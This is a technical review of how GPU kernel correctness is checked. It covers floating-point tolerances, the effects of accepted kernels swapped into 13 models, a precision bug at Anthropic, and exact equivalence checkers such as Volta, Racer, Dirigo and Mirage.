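Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set tolerances from measurements so that people who rent computing power can check that the provider ran the right model. They argue that requiring identical bits would mean giving up the vendors' fast libraries, so they instead ran four models on four types of NVIDIA GPU and recorded how much each operation's output varied. For language models, the resulting tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst case that rounding theory allows. Checks using these tolerances rejected no honest results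 and caught every attempt to change a model's answer by slightly altering values within the calculation. With the theoretical limits alone, up to 2.4% of such attempts succeeded on one model.

These tests compared vendors' kernels with each other. An AI-written kernel may add numbers in an order that none of the vendors' kernels uses, so its results could fall outside the measured range even if the kernel is correct.

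The measured variation also depends on which settings the tester changes. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and found no variation, so a tolerance based on those runs would require bitwise identical results. To get a useful range, the tester has to vary the batch size, the GPU and the library version, and so has to decide which of these differences are acceptable.

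Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measured a correct kernel's error on many inputs against an FP64 reference. For each operation and number format, Sarkar recorded the largest error in each test and set the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. The new tolerances were up to 2,184 times tighter than the old ones.

| | Old tolerance | Measured tolerance |
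|---|---|---|
| Tests that caught a faulty kernel | 1,805 of 2,467 (73.2%) | 2,034 of 2,467 (82.4%) |
| Tests that rejected a correct kernel | 0 of 1,882 | 20 of 1,882 (1.1%) |

False rejections could be more common in practice, because Sarkar set the tolerances and counted the rejections on the same data, from one GPU model. The tolerance also doesn't grow with the size of the output. For attention in FP16 it is 0.000023, but FP16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a correct kernel with outputs of that size could fail because a single value was rounded differently.

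Even a very tight tolerance can't guarantee that a language model will produce the same text. Cooper and colleagues found that at about 1% of positions, the most probable token is at most 10.5% more likely than the second most probable, and some pairs are much closer. Reducing rounding errors by a factor of ten makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, but they found no error size small enough to eliminate these changes.

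### Training on answers from a slightly different model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Laboratories usually write the answers with one program (the sampler) and update the model with another (the trainer). Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they use different kernels, orders of addition and number formats. They therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

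The standard update assumes that the answers come from the trainer's own probabilities, π. They actually come from the sampler's, μ. One can correct for this by weighting each answer $y$ by the ratio of the two. If $R(y)$ is the score, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

The left side is the intended update, and the right side computes it from the sampler's answers. Leaving out the ratio biases the update. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences can compound. If the trainer's probability were 0.1% higher than the sampler's for every token, the ratio for an answer of 4,096 tokens would be 1.001⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 60. In practice the differences partly cancel out.

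Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs. Without the correction, the model's scores collapsed partway through, at about the time the gap between sampler and trainer suddenly widened. Training went smoothly with the correction, and also without it when the lab made the sampler and trainer agree bit for bit, which reduced the gap to zero. On this evidence, stable training doesn't require identical bits, though the lab shows only one run of each kind.

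*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues that the correction repairs the update, but that the weights that work best with the trainer's kernels may not work best with the sampler's kernels, which will run the finished model. The paper recommends FP16 instead of BF16 because FP16's three extra fraction bits make rounding errors about eight times smaller. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this numerical gap, which stays roughly constant during training, from the gap that opens when the trainer has updated its weights but the sampler has not yet received them.

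When an agent speeds up one of the sampler's kernels, the new kernel's output can stay within tolerance of the old one's and still widen the gap between the sampler and the trainer. A test of the new kernel should therefore also compare the whole sampler's token probabilities with the trainer's, before and after the change.

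## What a tolerance lets through when accepted kernels run inside real models

Most kernel tests compare outputs with one PyTorch function, `torch.allclose`. Its documentation page, PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, gives the condition that every pair of corresponding numbers has to satisfy:

$$|\text{input}_i - \text{other}_i| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \times |\text{other}_i|$$

The absolute tolerance is atol, and the relative tolerance is rtol. A single number outside the allowance fails the whole output, and two NaNs count as different unless the tester sets an option. The order of the arguments matters slightly, because rtol multiplies only the second. Suppose both tolerances are 0.01 and a kernel returns 1.0202 where the reference returns 1. The kernel fails if the reference is the second argument, because the allowance is 0.02, but passes if the order is swapped, because the allowance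 rises to 0.020202.

KernelBench sets both tolerances to 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and 10⁻² for FP16 and BF16, and many other projects have copied these values. Wang and colleagues describe them as chosen empirically. Relative to rounding error, they are much stricter for BF16 than for the other two formats. Rounding one number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%, so a 1% tolerance allows two or three such errors to accumulate. The same 1% is about 20 times the largest single rounding error in FP16, and the FP32 tolerance is nearly 1,700 times the largest single rounding error in FP32.

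### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

The absolute part of the tolerance causes the most trouble. Suppose a kernel applies softmax to 4,096 roughly equal scores. The correct outputs add up to 1, so each is about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. A kernel that returns only zeros is off by about 0.00024 everywhere, so it passes at 10⁻² and fails at 10⁻⁴. With more than about 10,000 scores, it passes at 10⁻⁴ too, as happened with KernelBench's softmax task. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) measured how the largest error that escapes a tolerance of 10⁻² grows with row length. It rose from 39% of the correct output for rows of 64 numbers to 2,500 times the correct output for rows of 393,216.

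Attention scores inside a language model can be very uneven. One earlier token may get a weight of 0.5, and a kernel that returned zero for that weight would fail at either tolerance. Random test inputs rarely produce a row with such a large weight.

Tolerances also let through precision mistakes. Du and colleagues planted thousands of faults in correct kernels and kept the 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. KernelBench's test with a tolerance of 10⁻² missed 78.6% of the precision faults, such as a running total kept in 16 bits, but only 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign turned into a minus.

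KernelBench's developers have fixed part of this problem. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had dropped 43 tasks from its own version of the benchmark, some because their outputs were no larger than the tolerance. The lab repaired many such tasks, but the same update enlarged many inputs to make timings more reliable, and softmax outputs get smaller as rows get longer.

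Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimated that developers had loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. One test in vLLM set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5 while the kernel was reading from a wrong memory offset. A BF16 test in Liger-Kernel has an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

### Replacing kernels in 13 models

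In November 2026, Wang and colleagues measured what such tolerances let through by putting 1,160 published kernels into 13 open models that write text, answer questions, classify images or transcribe speech. All the kernels had passed the test at KernelBench's tolerances. Some came from CUDA-L1, an AI system trained to optimize kernels, and the rest from KernelBench's public leaderboard.

Each of the 2,739 experiments replaced only one operation in one model, everywhere the model uses it. The team ran the original and modified models on the same inputs and compared their final answers: the option chosen, the number at the end of a math solution, the image label or the transcript. The language models ran at temperature zero.

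| Result | Share of the 2,739 replacements |
|---|---|
| At least one final answer changed | 55.28% |
| At least one correct answer became wrong | 41.66% |
| At most 1% of answers changed | 77.8% |
| Accuracy stayed within 0.5 percentage points | 94.7% |
| Accuracy fell by more than 0.5 points | 4.42% |
| Accuracy rose by more than 0.5 points | 0.9% |

The median replacement changed 0.07% of the answers, but 24 replacements changed more than half, and 11 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. In a typical small change, a kernel that approximates the GELU function passed the BF16 test but caused an image classifier to label a sea lion as a weasel.

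The number format and the kind of task made a large difference. These are the median shares of answers that changed:

| Model and test | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, image labels (ImageNet-V2) | 0% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Qwen3-8B, math problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 2.40% | 18.00% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, math problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 5.90% | 33.45% |

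A multiple-choice answer depends on the scores for one token, but a math solution runs to many tokens, so it has many more chances to change. For Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, a third of the math answers changed in BF16, yet median accuracy fell by only 0.05 points. Only about 3% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many must have gone from wrong to right, so most of the changed answers were wrong both before and after.

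Cooper and colleagues found that moving a model running in BF16 to a different GPU can change much of the text it generates even when every kernel is correct, so a changed answer isn't evidence that a kernel is faulty.

### Rounding errors or bugs

All 11 drops above 50 points come from two models. Six are in ConvNeXT, an image classifier, and five are in Gemma-4-E4B on the multiple-choice test. The evidence suggests that bugs caused most or all of them.

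Wang and colleagues tested three accepted FP16 kernels for Gemma's lm_head, the last matrix multiplication, which gives every possible token a score. One changed no answers. Each of the other two lowered accuracy by 59.5 points, and for 840 of the 1,000 questions at least one answer option got a score of NaN or infinity, which made the prediction invalid. The study's worst replacement, in BF16, lowered Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 5.5%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so invalid predictions probably caused much of that drop too.

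In ConvNeXT, the faulty operation was the linear layer, which is also a matrix multiplication. Again, one of three kernels was harmless, but with each of the other two the model lost about 52 points on one set of images. Rounding doesn't explain these losses, because the final scores were off by an average of 0.80 in FP32, FP16 and BF16 alike, and a rounding error should be thousands of times smaller in FP32 than in BF16. The harmless kernel's error did vary this way, with average differences from 0.0000002 to 0.003 depending on the format.

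All three ConvNeXT kernels use the same formula and write each result to the same place. The main difference Wang and colleagues found in the source code is which GPU threads handle rows and which handle columns. That shouldn't change the result by itself, so the cause is still unclear.

The smaller losses look more like rounding. Outside ConvNeXT and Gemma's multiple-choice runs, 29 replacements lost more than one point, all in BF16, and none lost more than 2.2. On the math problems in BF16, a replacement typically changed about 30 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong. If a similar number changed from wrong to right, and all these changes were due to chance, the net change would have a standard deviation of about eight answers, or 0.8 points. Roughly one replacement in ten would then lose more than a point, and 23 of 202 did.

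The original model's confidence also helps tell the two apart. In replacements that changed at most 1% of the answers, 95.5% of the changes were on inputs where the original model's top two options were less than 5 percentage points apart, although such inputs made up only 11.3% of the total. Rounding has this effect because a small error can reverse only a close decision. Replacements that changed more than 10% of the answers also changed 62% of the answers where the original model's first choice had led by at least 50 points.

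A tighter tolerance wouldn't necessarily have caught the large failures. A matrix multiplication that returns infinity on a model's data can still be accurate on the test's data and pass at any reasonable tolerance. Shah and Shrestha point out that even a tolerance calibrated on correct kernels compares only the sizes of numbers.

### Adding noise on purpose

Wang and colleagues also ran 6,928 experiments in which they kept the original kernel and added random noise to its output. For each number in the output, they drew a noise magnitude between a tenth of a chosen limit and the full limit, then gave it a random sign. The limits ranged from 10⁻⁷ to the test's tolerance, which was 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and 10⁻² for the 16-bit formats.

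The same amount of noise had very different effects in different places. These results are for Gemma-4-12B on the multiple-choice test, in FP16 with noise of up to 0.01:

| Operation with noise | Answers that went from right to wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm after attention | 53.0% | −47.0 |
| Softmax in attention | 12.8% | −7.9 |
| Linear layer | 1.9% | −1.2 |
| lm_head | 0% | 0 |

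This is probably partly due to the size of the numbers. Noise of 0.01 is about 40 times as large as a softmax output of 0.00024, but FP16 numbers near a token score of 20 are about 0.016 apart, so rounding removes most of the noise. The lm_head also runs only at the end, while noise in an RMSNorm passes through all the later layers.

The last row is further evidence of bugs. Adding noise as large as the tolerance to lm_head changed no answers, but 9 of the 18 accepted kernels that replaced this operation in the same model lowered its accuracy by more than one point. (The 18 include other formats and the math problems.) Those 9 kernels probably had errors inside the model much larger than the tolerance they had passed.

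More noise usually changed more answers. In 996 of the 1,299 combinations of model, operation, format and test set, the largest amount of noise changed more answers than the smallest. But in 670 of them, the number of changed answers fell at least once as the noise grew, so a model that passes with a large error could fail with a smaller one. With Wav2Vec2, a speech recognizer, noise of up to 10⁻⁷ in one operation changed 34.0% of the transcripts, while ten times as much changed 28.5%. Only 60 combinations had a drop of more than one percentage point.

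Wang and colleagues used one random seed for the noise, one type of GPU and two sources of kernels. Operations with more accepted kernels count for more in the totals. The 55% is therefore not an estimate for kernels in general. Real errors can be biased or correlated, and so do more damage than random noise of the same size. The slack in a tolerance could also hide a difference that someone introduced deliberately. The team didn't test other tolerances or recommend a safe one.

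### A precision mismatch at Anthropic

Small numerical differences have also caused trouble in a commercial service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One was a routing error, another was a misconfiguration that sometimes put, for example, Thai characters in answers to English prompts, and the third began with rounding.

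Claude computed next-token probabilities in BF16. On Google's TPU chips, the compiler could run some later steps in FP32, which is faster there. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable. In a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4010, which rounds to 0.4004 in BF16. If one step finds the maximum in FP32 and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, the second step discards the top token, because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010. The two values differ by 0.15%, well within any commonly used BF16 tolerance.

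Anthropic noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The system used an approximate "top-k" operation to find the most probable tokens quickly. This operation was meant to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether this happened also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on.

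Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries it on a small group of servers first, but none of this revealed the problem. The company blames noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so an occasional wrong token may not lower a benchmark score. User reports helped more, but they were confusing because three bugs overlapped, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

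Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved some more steps to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Ways to set a tolerance

The error of a correct kernel depends heavily on its input, which a single fixed tolerance doesn't account for, though it is the easiest kind to use. Shi simulated correct BF16 kernels for the backward pass of RMSNorm. On ordinary random inputs, all of them passed with both tolerances at 0.00625. On rows of numbers close to zero, which RMSNorm scales up along with their rounding errors, they needed 0.125, 20 times as large.

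A tester can instead measure the errors of correct kernels for each operation and number format. Sarkar's rule for this rejected 1.1% of correct kernels in Sarkar's own data. When Shi applied the rule to later runs, it rejected 31% to 41% of correct kernels, depending on the library. Part of the gap is because Shi compared kernels with PyTorch's 16-bit or 32-bit output, while Sarkar used FP64. But Shi's variants of the rule, including some with an FP64 reference, still rejected at least 23%.

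Measured tolerances may work better on small pieces of a computation. *MKEvolve* (2026) describes a BF16 attention block for which an absolute tolerance of 10⁻³ rejects every correct output and one of 10⁻² misses two of five planted bugs. It therefore checks each intermediate result against a separate tolerance. A fused kernel would have to be split up first, because it combines several operations without writing out the results in between.

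Comparing a kernel and its reference with an FP64 version avoids blaming the kernel for the reference's errors. Shi found a gradient whose exact value was about 0.0014649. The Liger kernel returned 0.0014648, while PyTorch's BF16 reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A test against that reference would reject the more accurate program. PyTorch's developers compare with FP64 when they test their compiler on whole models, and they usually allow about three times the reference's own error. But in PyTorch's *Allow higher fp16 tolerance for phlippe_resnet on CUDA 12.8*, they raised the tolerance for a model whose error was four times the reference's.

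The allowance can also be calculated. Shah and Shrestha make it proportional to the square root of the number of terms in a sum, so a sum four times as long gets twice the allowance. Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate allowance for every number in the output, using the actual input and a short reference in which the tester lists where the kernel may round and to which format. The tool normally assumes that rounding errors average out to zero, so its allowances are tighter than worst-case bounds but hold only with high probability.

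Shi compared the methods on kernels from Liger and vLLM, and planted 53 faults in the Liger ones:

| Tolerance | Correct Liger runs rejected | Correct vLLM runs rejected | Liger faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's defaults for testing | 24.0% | 100% | 40 |
| 0.01, absolute and relative | 0.2% | 42.3% | 26 |
| numoracle | 0% | 0% | 50 |

Shi also tuned 400 sets of fixed tolerances. The sets that rejected at most 1% of the correct Liger runs in every input group caught at most 31 of the 53 faults. Numoracle's drawbacks are modest. A check takes about 80 times as long as the kernel, but that is only milliseconds, and the result is inconclusive on some extreme inputs. The tool can also miss real faults if the tester lists too many permitted roundings.

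None of these methods measures the effect on a model. A laboratory can set limits on that effect, for example that a new kernel may change at most 2% of a model's answers and turn at most 2% from right to wrong. Running the full model for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues used their noise experiments to train a simple statistical predictor that estimates both rates from the size of a kernel's error. With these limits, the predictor flagged 94% of the real replacements that exceeded a limit, and 16% of its flags were wrong. These figures are probably optimistic, because the predictor had been trained on noise results for the same models and operations, and the team chose some of the evaluation settings after looking at the results.

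A budget is also a poor way to find rare faults, since a test with 1,000 questions can easily miss a kernel that corrupts one request in 1,000. It would also help to save the inputs that an operation receives inside the model, run both kernels on them and apply the tolerance to the outputs. Wang and colleagues did something similar to investigate ConvNeXT. Such a test would have rejected the kernel at any tolerance on the questions where Gemma's scores became infinite or NaN.

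## How Volta proves two GPU kernels equal over the real numbers

A tolerance test can't distinguish a small difference caused by rounding from one caused by a mistake in the formula. Volta, a checker built by Driscoll and colleagues, avoids this problem by treating every number as an exact real number. It takes two PTX kernels and tries to prove that they compute the same function of their inputs. Besides the kernels, it needs only the launch size and the memory locations of the input and output tensors.

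### Running a kernel on symbols

Volta executes each kernel with letters in place of the input numbers, much as Necula's validator does for GCC. If a thread loads x₀ and x₁ and adds them, its register holds the expression x₀ + x₁. Thread numbers, loop counters and memory addresses remain numbers, so Volta can follow every branch and loop. When the kernel finishes, each output is an expression in the inputs.

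In the simple softmax kernel described earlier, each of four threads fills one slot of shared memory, waits at a barrier and then reads all four slots. Volta runs thread 0 until it reaches the barrier, then thread 1, and so on. Once all four are waiting, Volta releases them and resumes with thread 0.

For each memory location, Volta also records which threads have used it and which other threads have synchronized with them since. If the barrier is missing, thread 0 runs to the end and reads slot 1 along the way. When thread 1 later runs and writes to slot 1, Volta finds the earlier read with no barrier in between and reports a data race. If every unfinished thread is waiting at a barrier that can't open, Volta reports a deadlock.

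### From one schedule to all of them

A real GPU may run the threads in a different order. After the barrier, each of the four threads has six steps left. These steps can interleave in about 2.3 trillion ways, and Volta tries only one.

One schedule is enough because of a property called confluence. If two threads are each ready to take a step, and neither writes to a location that the other uses, both orders lead to the same state. By swapping neighboring steps like this, we can turn any schedule into any other, so all schedules produce the same output expressions. If two unordered steps do conflict, the kernel has a race, and Volta rejects it. Driscoll and colleagues proved confluence in Agda, a proof assistant. The proof requires each thread to access the same memory locations and reach the same barriers regardless of the input data.

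### Two versions of softmax

The softmax in FlashAttention reads the inputs one at a time, keeping a running maximum $m$ and a running sum $d$. For each new input $x$, it computes $m' = \max(m, x)$ and then

$$d' = d \cdot e^{m - m'} + e^{x - m'}.$$

The factor $e^{m-m'}$ adjusts the old sum to the new maximum. The paper's example has four inputs, but three are enough to show the pattern:

| After reading | Running maximum | Running sum |
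|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | $x_0$ | $1$ |
| $x_1$ | $M_1 = \max(x_0, x_1)$ | $e^{x_0-M_1} + e^{x_1-M_1}$ |
| $x_2$ | $M_2 = \max(M_1, x_2)$ | $(e^{x_0-M_1} + e^{x_1-M_1})\,e^{M_1-M_2} + e^{x_2-M_2}$ |

Since $e^{x_0-M_1} \cdot e^{M_1-M_2} = e^{x_0-M_2}$, the intermediate maximum $M_1$ cancels out of the last sum:

$$d = e^{x_0-M_2} + e^{x_1-M_2} + e^{x_2-M_2} = e^{-M_2}\,(e^{x_0} + e^{x_1} + e^{x_2}).$$

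The kernel divides $e^{x_i-M_2}$ by this sum, so $M_2$ cancels too, leaving the simple formula. The two floating-point results still generally differ, because the FlashAttention version rounds $e^{x_0-M_1}$, $e^{M_1-M_2}$ and their product separately, while the simple version rounds $e^{x_0}$ once.

### Deciding whether two expressions are equal

To do this algebra automatically, Volta rewrites each output as a fraction. The numerator and denominator are sums of terms of the form $p \cdot e^h$, where $p$ and $h$ are polynomials in the inputs. In general, Volta compares $a/b$ with $c/d$ by checking that $a \cdot d = c \cdot b$. It multiplies out both sides, collects terms with the same exponent, and compares their coefficients.

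This would reject correct kernels if two sums could have different coefficients and still be equal. Driscoll and colleagues proved that they can't. If

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x)\,e^{h_i(x)} = 0 \quad \text{for all } x,$$

and the exponents $h_i$ are all different and have no constant terms, then every $p_i$ is zero. For a single variable, the proof divides the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. As $x$ grows, all the other terms shrink toward zero, so the polynomial that belonged to that exponential must approach zero as well, and only the zero polynomial does. The same argument then applies to the terms that remain.

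Z3, a widely used general-purpose SMT solver, handled all 18 of the team's benchmarks without exponentials. But it failed on three FlashAttention kernels, even when given the rule $e^x e^y = e^{x+y}$, and stopped without an answer after more than five minutes on a single output number. Volta typically needed about 0.09 seconds per number.

### Guarantees and conditions

If Volta accepts two kernels, their outputs are equal for all real inputs and under every schedule. If it finds that two outputs differ, some real input makes them differ. It detects every race in the code it runs, and every race it reports can happen. All this holds only under conditions that exclude many kernels:

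| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Tensor sizes and the number of threads are fixed | A single proof for all input sizes |
| Branches and addresses don't depend on the data | Sorting, and selecting the top few values |
| Each thread block does the same job as its counterpart in the reference | Rewrites that divide the work among blocks differently |
| Threads synchronize only through barriers | The asynchronous copies that recent GPUs use |
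| The data goes through a short list of operations | RMSNorm, which needs a square root |

Volta checks most of these conditions and stops with an error if a kernel violates them. It also supports some operations that the completeness proof doesn't cover: maximums, which it handles only in common patterns such as softmax, and exponentials inside other exponentials. Volta could reject a correct kernel that uses these operations. The Agda proof covers only confluence, not the Rust program that does the checking.

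A bigger gap is that Volta compares only the first block of each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way. In one set of matrix multiplication benchmarks, this block computes one of 4,096 tiles of the output. A kernel that gives wrong results only in the last, partly filled block would pass the check. At the speed the team measured, checking all 4,096 blocks would take about six days on one processor core, although many cores could share the work.

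### Benchmarks and bugs

The team tested Volta on kernels from people, AI systems and a compiler. These are the times for the ones it proved equivalent to a reference:

| Kernels | Symbolic execution (seconds) | Comparing outputs (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sums from an NVIDIA tutorial | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 7 matrix multiplications from another tutorial | 30–45 | 89–94 |
| 3 versions of FlashAttention | 4–8 | 154 |
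| 1 AI-written convolution | 32 | 14 |
| 3 matrix multiplications by Claude Code | 28–40 | 13 |
| 3 matrix multiplications by the TileLang compiler | 1–19 | 2.5–60 |

The NVIDIA tutorial presents seven versions of its sum, each faster than the one before. Volta rejected the last three because of data races. It also found five known races in older versions of the molecular simulation package OpenMM and NVIDIA's training library Megatron-LM. It found none in the repaired code.

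Researchers at Stanford had used a language model to optimize the convolution over 13 rounds, until it ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. While checking it, Driscoll and colleagues noticed that GPUs tolerate some invalid reads. In their example, 64 threads read from a shared array of 48 numbers. The 16 extra threads never use what they read, so the output is right, and NVIDIA's memory checker can miss the error. Volta rejects such code, which could fail on future hardware.

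### Whole grids and production code

Most of these benchmarks are well-known kernels that one would expect to be correct. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) applied the same idea to 2,408 production kernels from 41 software projects. Its checker, Racer, also runs PTX on symbols, but it executes every block and can follow several launches in a row. It supports asynchronous copies and atomic additions. The order of atomic additions doesn't matter over the real numbers, so Racer collects them and adds them at once.

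Running whole grids is slow, so Racer proves one output equal and reuses the proof for others that differ only in which inputs they use. For one kernel with 8,192 outputs, it needed only 16 proofs. When its algebra software can't determine whether two expressions are equal, Racer substitutes specific numbers and calculates exactly, since a single difference is enough to refute equality. If neither this nor a further attempt with Z3 settles the question, Racer reports "unknown".

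| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one configuration | 1,698 (70.5%) |
| Flagged as a possible bug | 197 (8.2%) |
| Refused, for example because of unsupported instructions | 499 (20.7%) |
| Ran out of time | 14 (0.6%) |

Vu and Tan identified 82 bugs, 76 of them new, and maintainers or outside contributors had confirmed 41 of the new ones. One kernel computes its 64 results correctly and then overwrites the 4,032 numbers after them in memory. A test that checks only the output can't detect this. Vu and Tan estimate that even a tolerance test run on every possible input would find only 47 of the 82 bugs.

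Volta found only 9 of the bugs, mainly because it doesn't support many of the instructions in these kernels. The comparison favors Racer because it includes only bugs that Racer had helped find. Racer's proofs also depend on the reference being correct, and an AI agent drafted some of the references.

### One output, every input

Even a single block may have thousands of outputs. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, propose checking just a few. Their tool, Dirigo, uses Z3 to compare one output of the two programs on all inputs, whereas an ordinary test compares all the outputs on one input. This works well if, as they hypothesize, a mistake that few inputs reveal usually affects many outputs.

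In one example, a kernel should add up 64 numbers and apply GELU, but a wrong loop limit makes it add up only 32. With KernelBench's random inputs, the correct and incorrect sums are both so negative that GELU returns nearly zero for each. Across 400,000 simulated outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. But large enough inputs can make any output wrong, so a solver can find a counterexample at whichever output it checks.

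Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, all of which had passed KernelBench's test:

| Outcome | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Bug found | 600 |
| No bug at the outputs checked | 3,341 |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 |
| Unsupported | 1,872 |

Dirigo found 97.3% of the bugs within two minutes each. Of the 600 faulty kernels, 374 break the rules of GPU programming, for instance through data races, and 226 compute the wrong function. For 218 of those 226, Dirigo found the mistake in the first output it checked.

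This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems. The archive contains many near-copies, and the 226 kernels come from at most 13 different tasks. A method that samples outputs is also more likely to miss bugs that affect few outputs. Two of the bugs affected only about 0.3% and 0.1% of outputs, and Dirigo needed 32 and 1,289 checks to find them, even though it tests likely trouble spots such as block edges first.

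Checking every output gives a stronger result, and Dirigo did this for 1,646 kernels. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that it would take up to seven years for some of the others. Unlike Volta, Dirigo can compare a kernel directly with PyTorch code. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that even if Volta could check kernels against single PyTorch operations, it would apply to only about 242 of the 6,988 kernels, because most combine several operations.

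*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, ARRAY workshop, June 2026) describes a checker that also starts from PyTorch or Triton code and reduces both programs to formulas for Z3. It proved 16 KernelBench kernels correct and confirmed bugs in two that had passed numerical tests. It works only on kernels without loops, which excludes most matrix multiplications.

### Random tests without rounding

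Random tests can also avoid rounding if they use modular arithmetic. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for faster versions of AI programs and tests each candidate with whole numbers modulo a prime $p$. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. This arithmetic is exact, so regrouping a sum never changes the result, and a correct candidate always passes.

Wrong candidates usually fail, because two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. For example, $(x+y)^2$ and $x^2+y^2$ differ by $2xy$, which is zero only if $x$ or $y$ is zero. With $p = 227$, the two polynomials agree in 0.9% of tests.

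Exponentials are harder, because the rule $e^{x+y} = e^x e^y$ has to survive. Li and Wu (2025), in *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates*, replace $e$ with a whole number $a$ and use a second prime, $q$, inside exponents. They choose them so that $q$ divides $p-1$ and $a^q = 1$ modulo $p$. Take $p = 7$, $q = 3$ and $a = 2$, which works because 2³ = 8 = 1 modulo 7. If $x$ and $y$ are both 2, their sum is 1 modulo 3, and the rule holds:

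$$2^1 = 2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2^2 \cdot 2^2 = 16 = 2 \pmod 7.$$

With a single prime, the rule 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ = 2ᵃ · 2ᵇ would fail. For example, modulo 7, 4 + 5 ≡ 2, so the left side becomes 2² = 4, but the right side is 2⁴ · 2⁵ = 512 ≡ 1.

The proved limit on false acceptance is weak for a single test. If the difference between two programs has $k$ distinct exponential terms, Wu and colleagues show that a wrong candidate passes one test with probability at most about

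$$1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

For ten terms, this is 90%. Independent tests reduce it quickly, and 132 of them bring it below one in a million.

Mirage runs only one test during its search, with $p = 227$ and $q = 113$. The theorem also requires $q$ to be larger than $k^4$ times the degree of the polynomials, so even four exponential terms require $q$ above 256. The proved limit therefore doesn't apply when Mirage optimizes attention, which has far more terms. Wu and colleagues saw no false acceptances in practice and plan a stricter check for the final program. The test is reliable with high probability if a conjecture by Li and Wu is true, but they haven't proved it.

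The method can't handle ReLU, because numbers modulo a prime have no natural order and so can't be divided into positive and negative. It also runs on Mirage's own description of a program rather than compiled code, so it can't check a CUDA kernel an agent has written.

### What exact arithmetic misses

A limitation of all these checkers is that GPUs don't compute with real numbers. Volta treats a conversion from FP32 to BF16 as having no effect, so it can't detect a running total that stops changing because the kernel keeps it in BF16. It also can't detect overflow. In the softmax derivation, $M_2$ cancels whatever its value, so a kernel that subtracts the smallest input instead of the largest is equally correct over the reals. With the inputs 0 and 100, that kernel overflows in FP32 and returns NaN, as the plain softmax does.

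Driscoll and colleagues chose to compare kernels over the real numbers because a checker that required exact floating-point results would reject most fast kernels. They considered worst-case bounds on rounding error uninformative because contrived inputs make them huge. Some newer proofs include such bounds.

In return, exact arithmetic can expose mistakes that a tolerance hides. FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels, has a normalization kernel that needs the variance $v$ of its input. The kernel has stored $r = 1/\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correct way to recover the variance is

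$$v = \frac{1}{r^2} - \varepsilon,$$

but the kernel adds $\varepsilon$ instead and gets $v + 2\varepsilon$. Suppose $v$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.00001. The result is then three times too large, yet it is off by only 0.00002 and passes at KernelBench's FP32 tolerance of 0.0001. In exact arithmetic the difference is $2\varepsilon$, which isn't zero, so Racer can report it. Vu and Tan found six bugs that were hidden by tolerances in this way. They argue that such errors could add up over millions of training steps, but they don't show a training run that failed because of one.

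Exact arithmetic can also be too strict. One of the two bugs that Taneja and colleagues confirmed was a constant with too few digits. Its effect was about a hundredth of a typical tolerance, which many programmers would accept. Programmers also often replace GELU with a formula that takes less computation and gives nearly the same values. Dirigo has a setting that treats the two formulas as equal, and Biberstein and colleagues left it on for most of their experiments. Users of an exact checker therefore still have to decide which approximations to allow, but they can name each one instead of allowing every error below a certain size.

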